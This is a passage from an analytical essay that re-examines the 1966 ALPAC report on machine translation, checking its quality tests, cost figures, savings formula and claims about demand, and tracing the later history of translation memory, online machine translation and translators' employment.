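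The committee did add one sentence in favour of machine translation, noting that FTD staff postedited faster than they translated. According to the Arthur D. Little study, the FTD's translators each produced about 2,000 Russian words a day, while 28 posteditors were needed for 100,000 words a day, or nearly 3,600 each. These figures come from a working service, so they are arguably better evidence than a one-off test in which more than half the people had never postedited before, though the FTD's posteditors may have corrected less thoroughly.

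In an appendix on costs, ALPAC imagined an agency that needed 50,000 Russian words translated a day. Postediting would take 22 people, of whom 14 would be posteditors who knew Russian and eight would be typists and machine operators. The committee remarked that the agency "might as well hire a few more translators", but by its own estimate the agency would need 25 translators, eleven more people who knew Russian than postediting required.

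### Seven editors and ten translations

To compare quality, the committee had seven people rank ten translations, five from the JPRS and five from the FTD, from best to worst by how well they read. Six were science editors at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the seventh owned a translation agency. The committee first removed anything that identified the source of each text. Each judge's first choice earned 100 points, the second 90, and so on down to 10. The JPRS texts earned 2,350 points and the FTD texts 1,500.

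But only four of the FTD texts were postedited machine translations. The fifth was an unedited rough draft by a human translator, which the committee had deliberately included. Six of the seven judges ranked it last and the other ranked it second to last. Its 80 points counted towards the FTD's total. Without it, the FTD's average rises from 300 points per text to 355, compared with 470 for the JPRS.

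Carroll tested whether chance could explain the gap between the two agencies. He found that the judges agreed well about the individual texts, but a gap this large would arise by chance with a probability between 0.096 and 0.15. Researchers usually require less than 0.05, and the committee acknowledged that the result was not significant. Without the human draft, the same test gives a probability of about 0.19.

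A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two agencies had translated different documents. The JPRS texts included reports on Soviet construction, the chemical industry and agriculture, and all five were dated 6 November 1964. The FTD's machine translations were physics papers on subjects such as shock waves and heat exchange in a vacuum, dated from September 1962 to October 1964. An editor judging how well a translation reads is partly judging the original author. The judges also did not compare the translations with the Russian, so they would not have marked down a fluent mistranslation.

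Scores for the four machine texts also rose with their dates, from 260 points for the oldest to 530 for the newest, a paper on detecting remote explosions that outscored two of the five JPRS texts. Four papers on different subjects cannot show that the service was improving, but at least two of them dated from before the system became fully operational in February 1964, so they were a poor guide to what the Air Force was getting when the committee reported.

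In the appendix, ALPAC cautiously concluded that the JPRS translations were "somewhat better". In the main text, it said plainly that judges had found them better, and wondered why the Air Force paid more for its own translations than "superior and prompter JPRS translations would cost". Yet in its cost appendix, it graded both JPRS translations and postedited machine output "fair" for quality.

The reading tests by Orr and Small are better evidence, because students read the same articles in each form. The results suggest that postedited output was a little worse than good human translation, but Orr and Small did not test the JPRS's translations.

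### Sixty percent of the price

ALPAC took the FTD's prices from the Arthur D. Little study and the JPRS price from the JPRS itself. The table gives them all in the same unit.

| Kind of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Includes overhead? | Time to deliver | ALPAC's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTD staff translators | $40 | No | Not given | Good |
| FTD machine, postedited | $36 | No | 109 days on average | Fair |
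| Outside contractors for the FTD | $33 | Yes | About 75 days for 8,000 words | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Yes | 15 days for 50 pages (promised) | Fair |

In its appendix on the FTD, the committee wrote that the JPRS could do the same amount of work "for less than half the price", but the JPRS price was 60 percent of the FTD's. The committee had compared the JPRS's $16 per thousand words of English with the FTD's $36 per thousand words of Russian. A Russian text becomes about 35 percent longer in English, so the JPRS price for a thousand Russian words was $21.60 (16 × 1.35). The committee knew this, because it made the conversion itself in the cost appendix.

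The claim could still happen to be true. The FTD's $36 leaves out overhead and the cost of equipment, while the JPRS price includes overhead. If those costs added at least $7.02 per thousand words, about 19 percent, the JPRS was charging half the FTD's cost or less. The committee had no figure for the FTD's overhead or equipment.

The JPRS price is also an average over different kinds of work. The agency charged the same for every language and subject, and only 35 percent of its output in fiscal 1964 was scientific or technical. It paid translators $8 to $11 per thousand words for simple newspaper material and up to $20 for Chinese. A physics paper full of equations probably cost it more than a newspaper article, so the Air Force's business might not have stayed profitable at $16.

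The outside contractors are a closer comparison, since they translated for the FTD. Their $33 was about 9 percent below the machine's price, and the gap would be wider if it included the FTD's own overhead, which is unknown. In its cost appendix, ALPAC made the contractors look slightly cheaper still by cutting the consultants' figure for checking contractors' work from $2.97 to $1.50 per thousand words, because a person it trusted at the FTD had said the checking was unnecessary. It made no similar allowance for waste in the machine's operation.

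At the FTD, a staff translator cost about $23 per thousand words. With the machine, the FTD spent about $11 on a posteditor and nearly $8 on typing the text in, running the computer and printing the result. The computer halved the cost of skilled labour, but operating it used up most of that saving, leaving a net gain of about $4. The largest expense with the machine, about $14 for typing the final copy and adding the figures and equations, was the same for human translation.

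### 109 days

The FTD's machine translation service took an average of 109 days to process a document, or 44 days if it had high priority. The computer translated about 7,600 words an hour and the average document had about 8,000 Russian words, so machine translation took just over an hour of the 109 days. ALPAC blamed the rest on postediting, production, and the queues that formed because each document had to go through many operations in sequence.

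Outside contractors took about 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 75 days for a document of average length. The JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days and 100 in 30, but the committee did not check how often it met those times, whereas the FTD's 109 days was measured. The translated journals that the National Science Foundation supported took 15 to 26 weeks, so the FTD's time looks less exceptional.

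The committee's advice to the Air Force still mostly holds after these corrections. The JPRS was at least 40 percent cheaper at its standard rate and almost certainly faster, so it was the better buy for a reader who needed only a fair translation. The argument that its quality was also better is weak. The figures also come from one postediting service in its first months, when typing and layout caused much of the expense and delay, so they are poor evidence of what postediting would cost in a better-organized office.

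### Glossaries and past sentences

One of the 23 translators suggested that, instead of a rough translation, the computer should provide a vocabulary for the text and leave the translating to him. The German armed forces' agency at Mannheim was doing roughly this, and the committee admired it.

The agency had tested its glossaries with four translators, working in pairs, and four technical texts, translated from English into German. One translator in each pair had a list of every technical term in the text, in order, with German equivalents, and the other had ordinary dictionaries and access to experts. They then swapped methods for a second text. Translators needed 50 to 86 percent more time without the glossary, 66 percent on average, and made a third fewer errors with it. Swapping methods made the test better designed than the committee's own trial, which had no such control, but it involved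 only four translators, and the agency was testing its own invention.

The lists in that test were also complete, unlike the computer's. In a test run in February 1965, the agency used a small dictionary that it had compiled for the purpose, and some terms were still missing. Others were wrong in context. For example, where a passage described a destroyer serving as a "weather beacon", the computer gave German words for a buoy and a marker. ALPAC printed the agency's report of the run in an appendix without objecting to the specially prepared dictionary, although it had dismissed the 1954 demonstration for using text that was "simple, or selected".

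The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg had a different system. The translator underlined a difficult term, an operator typed in the whole sentence, and the computer searched its files for the sentences that shared the most words with it. It printed these with their translations, so the translator could see how others had dealt with the term. Each query added to the files. The evidence of benefit was an estimate by J. A. Bachrach, who ran the terminology office, that translators spent at least a quarter of their time on terms, and up to three quarters with difficult documents. Such a system could save at most that much time, and Bachrach had not measured how much it did save.

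### An "excellent" rating without a price

In its summary of costs, ALPAC rated machine-aided translation "excellent", the highest grade it gave any method. It estimated that its imaginary agency, translating 11 million Russian words a year, would spend about $310,000 on machine-aided translation, $400,000 on postedited machine output, or $440,000 on staff translators. But it wrote that it did not know the specific costs of either system.

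The committee reached its $310,000 estimate by halving the translators' pay, from $252,670 to $126,335, and adding the usual costs of final typing and proofreading. It said that both European agencies had indicated a saving of about half the translator's time. Mannheim's result was a smaller saving. Translators without a glossary needed 66 percent more time, so having one saved 40 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.66). Lippmann (1970) described the gain at the two agencies as about 50 percent more output, which saves only a third of the time. Mannheim's figure raises the total to about $341,000. Lippmann's raises it to about $357,000, which is more than the committee's estimate for outside contractors.

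Neither total includes the cost of the computer or of typing in the terms. The committee left these out because it expected better quality to make up for them, but better quality would not have lowered the agency's costs. At Mannheim's rate of saving, the agency could spend up to about $5.20 per thousand words on glossaries before translating with them cost more than postediting. The FTD spent $7.30 on typing and processing full texts, and glossaries need only the underlined words, so translating with glossaries would probably still have cost less than postediting at the FTD. It would still have cost much more than the JPRS's $237,600.

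ALPAC held postediting to a stricter standard than the glossaries made to help human translators. It judged postediting with an audit by outside consultants, a trial with 23 translators and a blind ranking, and it wanted savings from machine output "demonstrated conclusively". It accepted the glossaries on the word of their developers, though no independent reviewer had rated any translation made with them. In its defence, the committee called its cost estimates rough, offered them "with diffidence", and recommended further studies of machine aids. Trying the glossaries on thin evidence was also less risky, because a translator can ignore a bad glossary entry more easily than a posteditor can ignore a bad sentence.

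The committee's enthusiasm turned out to be justified. Krollmann, who had helped to run the Mannheim tests, reported in *Linguistic data banks and the technical translator* (1971) that the glossaries had been in use for several years and were a great success with translators after some initial reluctance. He also proposed storing past translations on tape, so that translators could search them for passages and, when a document was revised, retype only what had changed. The Luxembourg system became Eurodicautom, the European Commission's term bank. Its head, Goetschalckx, recalled in *EURODICAUTOM* (1979) that the aim had been a more efficient tool that let translators work as they had before.

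Translators now commonly use translation memory, software that stores earlier sentences with their translations and suggests them when a similar sentence comes up. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, find the same function in the two systems that ALPAC described. The Luxembourg system is closer to translation memory because it matched whole sentences, although its purpose was to find the right term.

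Krollmann was less optimistic than the committee about the cost. ALPAC had written that small, inexpensive computers would be enough for machine aids. Krollmann was describing a larger system, with several linked dictionaries and archives. He thought that a translation service should share a computer with other users, and that the system was worth its cost only with a large clientele. His own agency's data bank received hundreds or thousands of requests a day. An office of 25 translators, like the one in the committee's estimate, might not have needed such a system.

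## Did unedited output lose money once readers' time was counted?

Postediting and typing a final copy made up most of the FTD's costs. Without them, a machine translation cost $7.63 per thousand Russian words, about a third of the JPRS price. ALPAC objected to giving readers this raw output because agencies also pay them by the hour, and they read machine English slowly. Its cost appendix has an equation for the number of readers at which their lost time outweighs the saving. Pierce's draft of May 1965 has no such calculation, so the committee probably added it in the three months before it submitted its report.

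### An agency with fifty analysts

The appendix compares eight ways of supplying an imaginary agency with Soviet literature. Fifty of the agency's analysts work on Russian material, and each earns $12,000 a year. The committee added a third of their salaries for leave, retirement and similar costs, bringing the payroll to $800,000 a year. Each analyst reads 1,000 Russian words a day on 220 days a year, so together they read 11 million words a year.

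| Method | ALPAC's grade for quality | Cost of 11 million Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Staff translators who dictate | Good | Under $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| JPRS | Fair | $240,000 |
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Postedited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine-aided translation | Excellent | $310,000 |
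| Analysts who read Russian | None given | $0 |

The committee preferred the last row. It calculated that fair or good translations added 30 to 55 percent to the cost of employing the analysts, and it cited studies in which scientists learned to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The zero leaves out the cost of those lessons. At the committee's rate of $10 for an hour of an analyst's time, 200 hours for each of the fifty analysts would cost $100,000, about five months of JPRS translations. The zero also assumes analysts would read Russian as fast as English. Even so, teaching them Russian looks like a good investment for an agency whose analysts stay for a few years.

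The committee graded raw output "unsatisfactory" partly because the two attempts it knew of to give such output to analysts had failed. At the FTD, according to the Arthur D. Little consultants, readers had generally disliked the machine translations until posteditors began to correct them.

### The savings formula

The committee's equation gives the saving per thousand words when an agency uses raw output instead of human translation:

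S = CH − CM − W × N × (TM − TH)

| Symbol | Meaning | ALPAC's value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Saving from raw output, per 1,000 words | To be calculated |
| CH | Cost of human translation, per 1,000 words | $21.60 (the JPRS price) |
| CM | Cost of raw output, per 1,000 words | $7.63 |
| W | Cost of an hour of a reader's time | $10.00 |
| N | Number of people who read the translation | Varied from 1 to 615 |
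| TM | Hours needed to read 1,000 words of raw output | 0.16 |
| TH | Hours needed to read 1,000 words of human translation | 0.08 |

The $7.63 consists of $4.09 for typing in the Russian, $3.21 for the computer and $0.33 for printing the English. The consultants had found that people read well-written English at 200 words a minute, or about 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. The committee doubled that time for raw output because Carroll's raters had spent about twice as long on machine-translated sentences.

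Unedited output saves the agency $13.97 (21.60 − 7.63) once, however many people read the text, but each reader loses 0.08 hours, which costs the agency 80 cents. The agency is still 37 cents ahead with 17 readers but loses 43 cents with 18. Hutchins rounds the break-even point up to 20 readers in his summary of the report.

On the FTD's average document of 8,000 Russian words, raw output would save about $112, and each reader would need 38 more minutes.

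The committee did not apply the formula to its own imaginary agency. By the committee's own method, raw output was the cheapest translation this agency could get, even with readers' time included. The agency's fifty analysts read 11 million words a year between them, and the cost table covers the translation of 11 million words, so each text has exactly one reader. An analyst there spends only about seven minutes a day reading translations, so doubling that time costs little. At $13.17 per thousand words, raw output would save the agency about $145,000 a year compared with the JPRS.

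### Slips in the arithmetic

Several of the committee's numbers are wrong. ALPAC printed a loss of $40.13 per thousand words for 80 readers, but the formula gives $50.03. It printed $127.03 instead of $126.03 for 175 readers, and its loss for 615 readers is ten cents too high. The same figures appear in the National Academy of Sciences' scan of the appendix, *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, so they are not typing errors in a later copy. The scanned volume lists a third printing, from December 1967, so the committee apparently never corrected them.

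The hourly wage is also wrong. An analyst who earns $12,000 for 220 days of work earns $54.55 a day, but the committee used $60, which would be right for 200 days. With the added third, the correct cost is $72.73 a day, or $9.09 an hour. The error overstated the cost of readers' time, which made machine translation look worse.

Another error favoured the machine. The two prices are per thousand Russian words, but the reading times are per thousand English words. The committee had adjusted the JPRS price for the greater length of the English but did not adjust the reading times, although a thousand Russian words become 1,350 English words in translation. It also rounded the time to read a thousand words at 200 words a minute from 0.083 hours down to 0.08.

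With these three corrections, each reader's lost time costs $1.02 per thousand Russian words instead of 80 cents, and the break-even readership falls from 17 to about 14. The errors partly cancel each other, and correcting them slightly strengthens the committee's case.

### How much time readers really lost

The assumption that raw output takes twice as long to read affects the result much more than the slips do. It comes from Carroll's raters, who were judging isolated sentences. In the main text of its report, the committee used a much smaller figure, writing that readers of raw output were 21 percent slower in a test where students answered questions on whole articles. If they needed 21 percent more time instead of 100 percent, the break-even readership would rise from 17 to about 83.

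That figure is too high, because a 21 percent loss of speed means about 27 percent more time. With the extra time that Orr and Small measured, the break-even readership is 64 in physics, 66 in the earth sciences and 117 in electrical engineering.

Even these numbers probably make raw output look better than it was. Orr and Small's students read far more slowly than 200 words a minute because they were also answering questions. A third of the physics test had about 6,700 words of text, and it took them 87 minutes with human translation and 110 with raw output. The difference is about 3.5 minutes per thousand words, not much less than the 4.8 minutes the committee assumed. If the formula uses the extra minutes instead of the percentage, the break-even readership is 24 in physics, 29 in the earth sciences and 35 in electrical engineering.

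The extra minutes are the better measure in one respect. Reading the questions took the same time with either translation, so that time cancels out. But the students also searched the text for answers, which someone reading an article once would not do, so the minutes may overstate the loss. For physics, the true loss is probably between the two results. The table shows both results beside other changes to the committee's assumptions. The last column corrects the wage, the word count and the rounding.

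| Assumption | Break-even readership, ALPAC's values | Break-even readership, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output takes twice as long to read | 17 | 14 |
| The same, but computer time is free | 21 | 17 |
| The same, but raw output costs nothing at all | 27 | 21 |
| Raw output takes 50 percent longer | 35 | 27 |
| Physics test, extra minutes | 24 | 19 |
| Physics test, 27 percent more time | 64 | 50 |

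Cheaper machine output would have changed the result less than better translations. If the FTD had produced raw output at no cost, the break-even readership would have risen only from 17 to 27. If a better program had halved the extra reading time, it would have risen to 35, and it would have kept rising without limit as machine English approached human English. People in the field also hoped for machines that could read printed Russian. These would have removed the need for typing, which was the largest part of the $7.63, but the break-even readership would have risen only to 23. Pierce's draft left developing them to larger fields that needed them more, such as the Post Office.

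Readers can also get faster with practice. By their fourth machine-translated passage, Pfafflin's readers needed only about 3 percent more time than for a human translation. At that rate, the break-even readership would be about 580. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on a gap of a tenth of a minute in a small experiment. But a trial with regular readers of raw output would have been cheap to run, and the answer to the committee's question depended on the result.

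### A rougher human translation

The committee admitted that the JPRS was not the right comparison. It wrote that raw output should be compared with an "equally inelegant product", such as an uncorrected dictated translation. It used the JPRS price because it did not know what dictated translations cost.

ALPAC's own figures allow a rough estimate of how dictation would change the comparison. A staff translator's time cost $22.97 per thousand Russian words, and one agency had found that dictation doubled a translator's daily output on suitable texts, which would cut that cost to about $11.50. A typist earned about half a translator's pay and could type up the equivalent of 6,000 Russian words a day, which adds about $3.70. Compared with a dictated translation at roughly $15, raw output would break even at between 9 and 10 readers instead of 17. ALPAC's main text cites an experiment in which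 dictation took only a quarter of the usual time. At that speed, raw output would be cheaper only for texts with one or two readers.

These estimates leave out overhead, and dictation works best for texts with few figures and equations. Still, Carroll's raters found quick human translations far clearer than any machine translation. This was a stronger argument against raw output than the one the committee made.

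### 175 copies, 175 readers

To estimate how many people read a translation, the committee asked how many copies agencies made. One agency routinely made 175 copies of each translation from the open literature, which accounted for about 90 percent of the documents it had translated. The rest were classified, and it made one copy of each, which the requester could duplicate. The committee assumed that each copy had one reader, who read the whole text.

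The committee then applied this agency's distribution to the 11 million words of its imaginary agency. It calculated that an agency using machine translation for everything would lose $1,257,597 a year, based on a loss of $127.03 per thousand words on 90 percent of the words, or 9.9 million. An agency using the JPRS for everything would forgo $14,487, based on a saving of $13.17 per thousand on the other 1.1 million words. Correcting the printed $127.03 lowers the larger figure by $9,900, but also correcting the wage, the word count and the rounding raises it to about $1.63 million.

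The calculated loss cannot apply to the agency in the cost table. It implies about 138,600 extra hours of reading a year, enough to occupy 79 people full time, but the agency has only fifty analysts on Russian material. The loss is also larger than those analysts' entire payroll.

ALPAC assumed that all 175 people who received a free copy would read it from beginning to end, which is doubtful even for the agency that made the copies. Elsewhere in its report, the committee complained that the government was producing translations for which there was no definite reader, and it recommended a study to guard against translations "that are never read". It also considered a circulation of 200 very small for one translated journal, remarking that it "comes close to providing individual service". In his draft, Pierce more bluntly called the figure "pretty far down in the barrel".

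The size of the loss depends almost entirely on how many of the 175 recipients are assumed to read each document. If 20 read it, the loss on the 9.9 million words falls from over $1.2 million to about $20,000. If ten read it, the agency saves about $59,000. The committee had no data on the actual number of readers. The consultants' estimate of 615 was no better, since it counted the people in the Air Force's research community who might be expected to share an interest in the average document, not those who read it.

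However, unedited output starts to lose money once about one recipient in ten reads the document, and some copies surely had several readers. The committee may therefore have been right that human translation was the better buy for widely distributed documents, but it had no basis for putting the loss above a million dollars.

The formula favours a mixed policy, with unedited output for texts that only one person wants and human translation for the rest. The committee recognized this but argued that the volume would be too small to justify a computer and its staff. That was reasonable for a single agency, since the 1.1 million words a year in the committee's example would have taken the FTD's system about eleven working days. But the FTD's system already existed, and the committee did not consider whether several agencies could share it.

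### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The committee had good reason to offer its estimates "with diffidence", since the formula leaves out a good deal. But it deserves credit for counting readers' time. The FTD's prices covered only the cost of producing a translation, so comparing them would favor the cheapest translation, however much time readers lost to its poor quality.

Some of the omissions favoured machine translation. The $7.63 came from a study that left out overhead, while the JPRS price included it. If overhead had doubled the cost of raw output, the break-even readership would have been about 8. The formula also leaves out the cost of developing a system and keeping its dictionary up to date. *Economic Aspects of Machine Translation* (Van Slype, 1982) later counted such costs, comparing human and machine translation on investment in systems and dictionaries, operating costs,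 staff and delay.

The formula also includes the cost of slow reading but not of misunderstanding. Orr and Small's physics students got more answers wrong with raw output as well as reading it more slowly, so their time per correct answer rose by 41 percent. Using that figure lowers the break-even readership for physics from 64 to 43. This adjustment still counts a mistake only as lost time, but an analyst who misreads a Russian result without noticing may do more harm than one who reads slowly.

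The formula also left out factors that favored the machine, including speed. Raw output skipped the postediting and production that caused most of the FTD's delay, so it could have reached a reader much sooner than a JPRS translation. In *Technical Evaluation*, his review of a study of fully automatic translation, Pankowicz (1971) stressed the study's finding that timeliness mattered more and more to users of scientific translations. He also quoted Kurt Gingold, a translator whom ALPAC had consulted, who wrote that the English version of a foreign journal might appear a year or more after the original, which was a particular handicap for industry.

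The formula's most important omission is texts that nobody would have paid a person to translate. It measures savings against the price of human translation, so it applies only where the agency would otherwise have bought one. Suppose a single analyst wants to know whether an article of 8,000 Russian words is worth reading. On the committee's figures, raw output costs $74, including the analyst's time, and a JPRS translation costs $179. The analyst could look at the raw output of every such article and order JPRS translations of only the useful ones. That would cost less than sending every article to the JPRS if fewer than about six in ten turned out to be worth translating.

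Falling costs mattered most when a document had a single curious reader. If it had many readers, even free raw output could not make up for the time they lost. For one curious reader, each drop in the price of computing or typing made less interesting articles worth looking at. The committee left such readers out of its calculation because it believed translators already covered all the Soviet literature for which there was any obvious demand.

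## Was it true that nobody needed machine translation?

The committee's belief that translators already met every obvious demand strongly influenced its advice. After describing the poor state of machine translation, ALPAC wrote that a "pressing need" for it might have changed its view, but that it had found none.

### Translators looking for work

In October 1962 the US government employed 453 translators and clerk-translators worldwide, 262 of them in the United States. Few left their jobs, although they earned about $6,850 a year and the median government scientist earned $9,000. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 more translators on its rolls looking for full-time or part-time work, and no open requests for a full-time translator. The JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract, used about 300 of them in an average month, and could double its output immediately. Some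 translators would work for $6 per thousand words or less.

These figures are good evidence that an agency with money could find a translator, but weaker evidence that it could find a suitable one. The experts who advised ALPAC ranked knowledge of the subject above knowledge of the foreign language. Yet the committee's appendix groups the people on the Washington rolls only by language, and it gives numbers only for less common languages, such as 21 for Mandarin and 11 for Hindi, with no figure for Russian. The JPRS's part-time translators had other jobs, so those without an assignment in a given month were not necessarily looking for one.

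ALPAC also surveyed the 45 information facilities, most of them in government, that had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. Twenty-five replied. Nine clearly confirmed the problem, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorized positions. Only one, a research centre outside government, blamed a lack of qualified translators. Six said they were not limited, and most of the others had no translation function or too few requests to justify permanent staff. ALPAC concluded that there was no shortage of translators, though there might be a shortage of posts, which was "a fiscal problem" for the agencies and not for offices that funded machine translation research.

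This conclusion does not follow. A facility that cannot pay for another translator gets less translation than it wants because translation is expensive, and the sponsors of machine translation hoped to make translation cheaper. The survey showed that the government had enough translators, but cheaper translation might have eased the problems at seven of the nine facilities that had one.

### A small business

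The committee collected the best available estimate of what the government spent on translation.

| Source of translations | Period | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Fiscal 1963 | 5.3 |
| Commercial agencies | Fiscal 1964 | 3.6 |
| Overseas programme under Public Law 480 | Fiscal 1965 | 1.5 |
| JPRS | Fiscal 1964 | 1.3 |
| National Science Foundation, domestic | Fiscal 1965 | 1.1 |
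| FTD machine translation | March to October 1964 | 0.27 |
| Total | | 13.07 |

ALPAC added to the government's $13 million an estimated $7.5 million for commercial agencies, a figure from the New York agency owner Bernard Bierman, and perhaps $2 million for translators on private payrolls. That made about $22 million a year for the whole country. This total may count some money twice, because the $13 million already includes $3.6 million that the government paid to commercial agencies. If Bierman's estimate covered the agencies' government customers, the national total was nearer $19 million.

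The committee argued against lavish research spending on "a relatively small business that is doing the job satisfactorily". It was puzzled that anyone wanted to mechanize an economically depressed industry with fewer than 5,000 full-time and part-time workers. The small amount spent on translation does limit what machines could save on existing work, since they can't save more than that work costs. But spending depends on both price and quantity, so a small total doesn't show how much more translation people would buy if the price fell.

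The growth of the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) suggests that customers might buy a lot more translation if it were cheap. The JPRS published 38,000 pages in its first sixteen months, from March 1957 to June 1958, and 273,449 pages in fiscal 1964. Its annual output grew almost tenfold in six years. Some of this work must have moved from other suppliers, but ALPAC recorded the growth without considering what it implied about demand for a cheap service.

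### Learning Russian instead

ALPAC thought Americans were lucky to need little translation, because English was the main language of science. It cited a count by Robert Beyer, the translator who had complained about postediting. Of 3,000 abstracts in *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent were of papers in English and 14 percent of papers in Russian. Beyer had also counted 350 physics abstracts in a Soviet abstracting journal, where the Russian share was higher, with 63 percent of papers in English and 24 percent in Russian.

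The committee recommended lessons for people who read a lot of Russian. It cited studies that put the time needed at 200 hours or less, and an article in *Science* reporting that 16 to 32 hours of classes were enough to pick out papers of interest. The Defense Language Institute offered a ten-week, 300-hour course, though this included some conversation.

For one analyst, 200 hours of lessons cost $2,000 in working time, enough to buy JPRS translations of about 93,000 Russian words, or eleven or twelve average-length documents. The lessons therefore suited an analyst who read Russian every day, but not a chemist who needed two Russian articles a year. The committee aimed its advice at heavy users, and for them it was reasonable. But it also noted that government staff had left the institute's courses largely unused, which suggests they or their employers valued the time more highly than the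 committee did.

### Too much translation

ALPAC worried more about an excess of translation than about a shortage. American societies were publishing whole Soviet journals in English, and a 1962 study had asked referees for comparable American journals to judge 102 of the translated articles. The referees would have accepted 31 percent of the physiology papers, 23 percent of the biophysics papers and 76 percent of the cancer papers. In a survey of American chemists, twice as many preferred translations of single articles when they needed them as preferred complete translated journals. The committee thought it "futile to try to guess what someone may at some time want translated". It wanted routine translation only for publications with a reasonably assured paid circulation, and everything else to be translated on request.

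That was a sensible way to ration an expensive service, but the referees could identify the weak papers only because someone had already translated them. Readers could have used raw machine output to do some of that sorting.

The committee also quoted a letter from a Department of Defense research organization that wanted fewer routine translations. In the same letter, the organization complained that the available services did not cover its technical areas deeply enough, and that it could not quickly get the further articles and Soviet patents it kept requesting. ALPAC used the letter to support its view that there was too much translation, but the letter is also evidence of demand that translators were not meeting.

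### Demand at a lower price

Under Public Law 480, the US government sold surplus crops abroad for foreign currencies that it could spend only in the buyer's country. The National Science Foundation used some of this money to pay for translations in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia. Scientists in federal agencies chose the texts and asked for five times as much as the programme could supply. ALPAC refused to count this as a shortage, because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

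The objection is partly right. People will request a free translation that they would not pay a dollar for, so the excess requests did not prove that the government should buy five times as much translation at the going rate. But they did show that scientists wanted to read far more texts than anyone was translating. Some of those requests would have been worth meeting at prices below the JPRS's, including the price of unedited machine output.

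The committee measured demand for translation at one price and treated it as demand at every price. Idle translators showed that agencies were buying as much translation as they wanted at 1964 prices. But the committee's counts left out people put off by the price, except for the free programme's unmet requests and the facilities without enough posts. When a technology greatly lowers a price, most of its users may be such people, so a survey of existing customers will tend to underestimate demand for it.

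ALPAC's best argument was that agencies were short of readers rather than translations. It had heard that the use of translation was "analyst-limited", meaning that agencies had nobody to read any additional material. It also considered it decisive that no intelligence organization it encountered was demanding more money for human translation. If analysts have no spare hours, cheaper translation helps them little, and machine output that takes longer to read makes things worse. This argument is strong for full-time analysts with a fixed pile of documents, but weaker for someone who would look at one page that he otherwise could not read. Several agencies did want more money for machine translation, which the committee called ironic. They may have been following a fashion or wanted speed or coverage that existing services did not give them, but the committee did not discuss their reasons.

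### Other readers and other languages

Hutchins criticizes ALPAC for looking only at the US government's need to read Russian and ignoring commerce, industry and other languages in an expanding world economy. He thinks the report reinforced an "Anglo-centric insularity" that held back American work on multilingual computing while Europe and Japan made progress.

In the committee's defence, it answered the question its sponsors had asked. The three agencies wanted advice on their own programmes, and they had paid mainly for translation from Russian. ALPAC also limited its finding of no shortage to translation into English. Readers who took "no pressing need" to apply to translation everywhere went beyond its evidence.

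Still, the committee had signs of a wider need. It observed that English-speaking scientists needed translation less than scientists with any other native language, which implies that most of the world's scientists needed it more. The Luxembourg office whose computer the committee admired served an organization with four official languages, none of them English.

In the 1960s machine translation had few users, and they accepted crude output for the sake of speed, according to Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*. From the mid-1970s the demand came from multilingual administrations and international trade, and in Europe, Canada and Japan it exceeded what traditional translation services could handle. In 1976 Canada got Météo, a Montreal University system that translated weather reports, and the Commission of the European Communities installed Systran to cope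 with its growing paperwork. The US Air Force, which ALPAC had advised to rely on the JPRS, had begun using Systran in 1970.

### A trillion words a month

Free online services brought machine translation to the general public, first Babelfish in the late 1990s and then Google Translate from 2006. Google's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion users a month ask the company for help with translation, and that they translate around a trillion words a month. The service covers almost 250 languages.

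The lowest price ALPAC found any agency paying was $9 per thousand words. Even at that price, the $22 million the United States spent on translation each year would have bought only about 2.4 billion words. People now translate that many words with Google's services in under two hours.

The two figures measure different things. Google's is worldwide and includes everyday phrases that no government agency would have sent to the JPRS, such as "Thank you", the phrase people translate most often. Better quality also explains much of the growth, since few people would use a free service that produced phrases like "cages of different fabrics". The committee was right that demand for a free commodity is enormous, but wrong to assume that it could be ignored.

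The most common language pair Yao lists is English to Spanish, and the others are also from English, into languages such as Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. ALPAC took the dominance of English as a reason why translation mattered little, but that dominance gives people who do not read English a reason to translate.

### What happened to translators

The number of American translators grew for decades while machine translation developed. ALPAC put the labour force at under 5,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, the United States had about 73,900 jobs in these two occupations in 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the modern one includes people who interpret speech and sign language, but human translation clearly outgrew the small, stagnant business that the committee described.

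Free machine translation seems to have slowed that growth. The Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more, and demand for foreign language skills fell too. In an essay for Convoco, Frey estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

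The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate for 2023, reported by the language industry news site Slator, was about 78,300 jobs, a drop of about 6 percent in two years. The Bureau projects growth of 2 percent from 2025 to 2035, but this forecast deserves little weight. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau's statisticians explain that they assume technology will progress at its historical pace, and that their methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if it moves much faster.

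ALPAC was surprised that many translators in its trial were willing to postedit for less than their usual rate. Agencies now often insist on a lower rate for postediting. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*, 2026) that an agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to postediting, and another reported cuts of about half. Experienced translators described postediting as harder than translating, and many refused to do it. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. In Britain, 36 percent of translators in a January 2024 Society of Authors survey had already lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024).

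China has a much larger profession, with about 6.87 million people working in translation, a number still growing by 0.9 percent a year. But companies there now deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40 percent by postediting, according to *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊文扬, 2026) in the *Southern Metropolis Daily*. The industry's recorded output fell in 2025, but the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so it is a poor guide to how much translation people bought.

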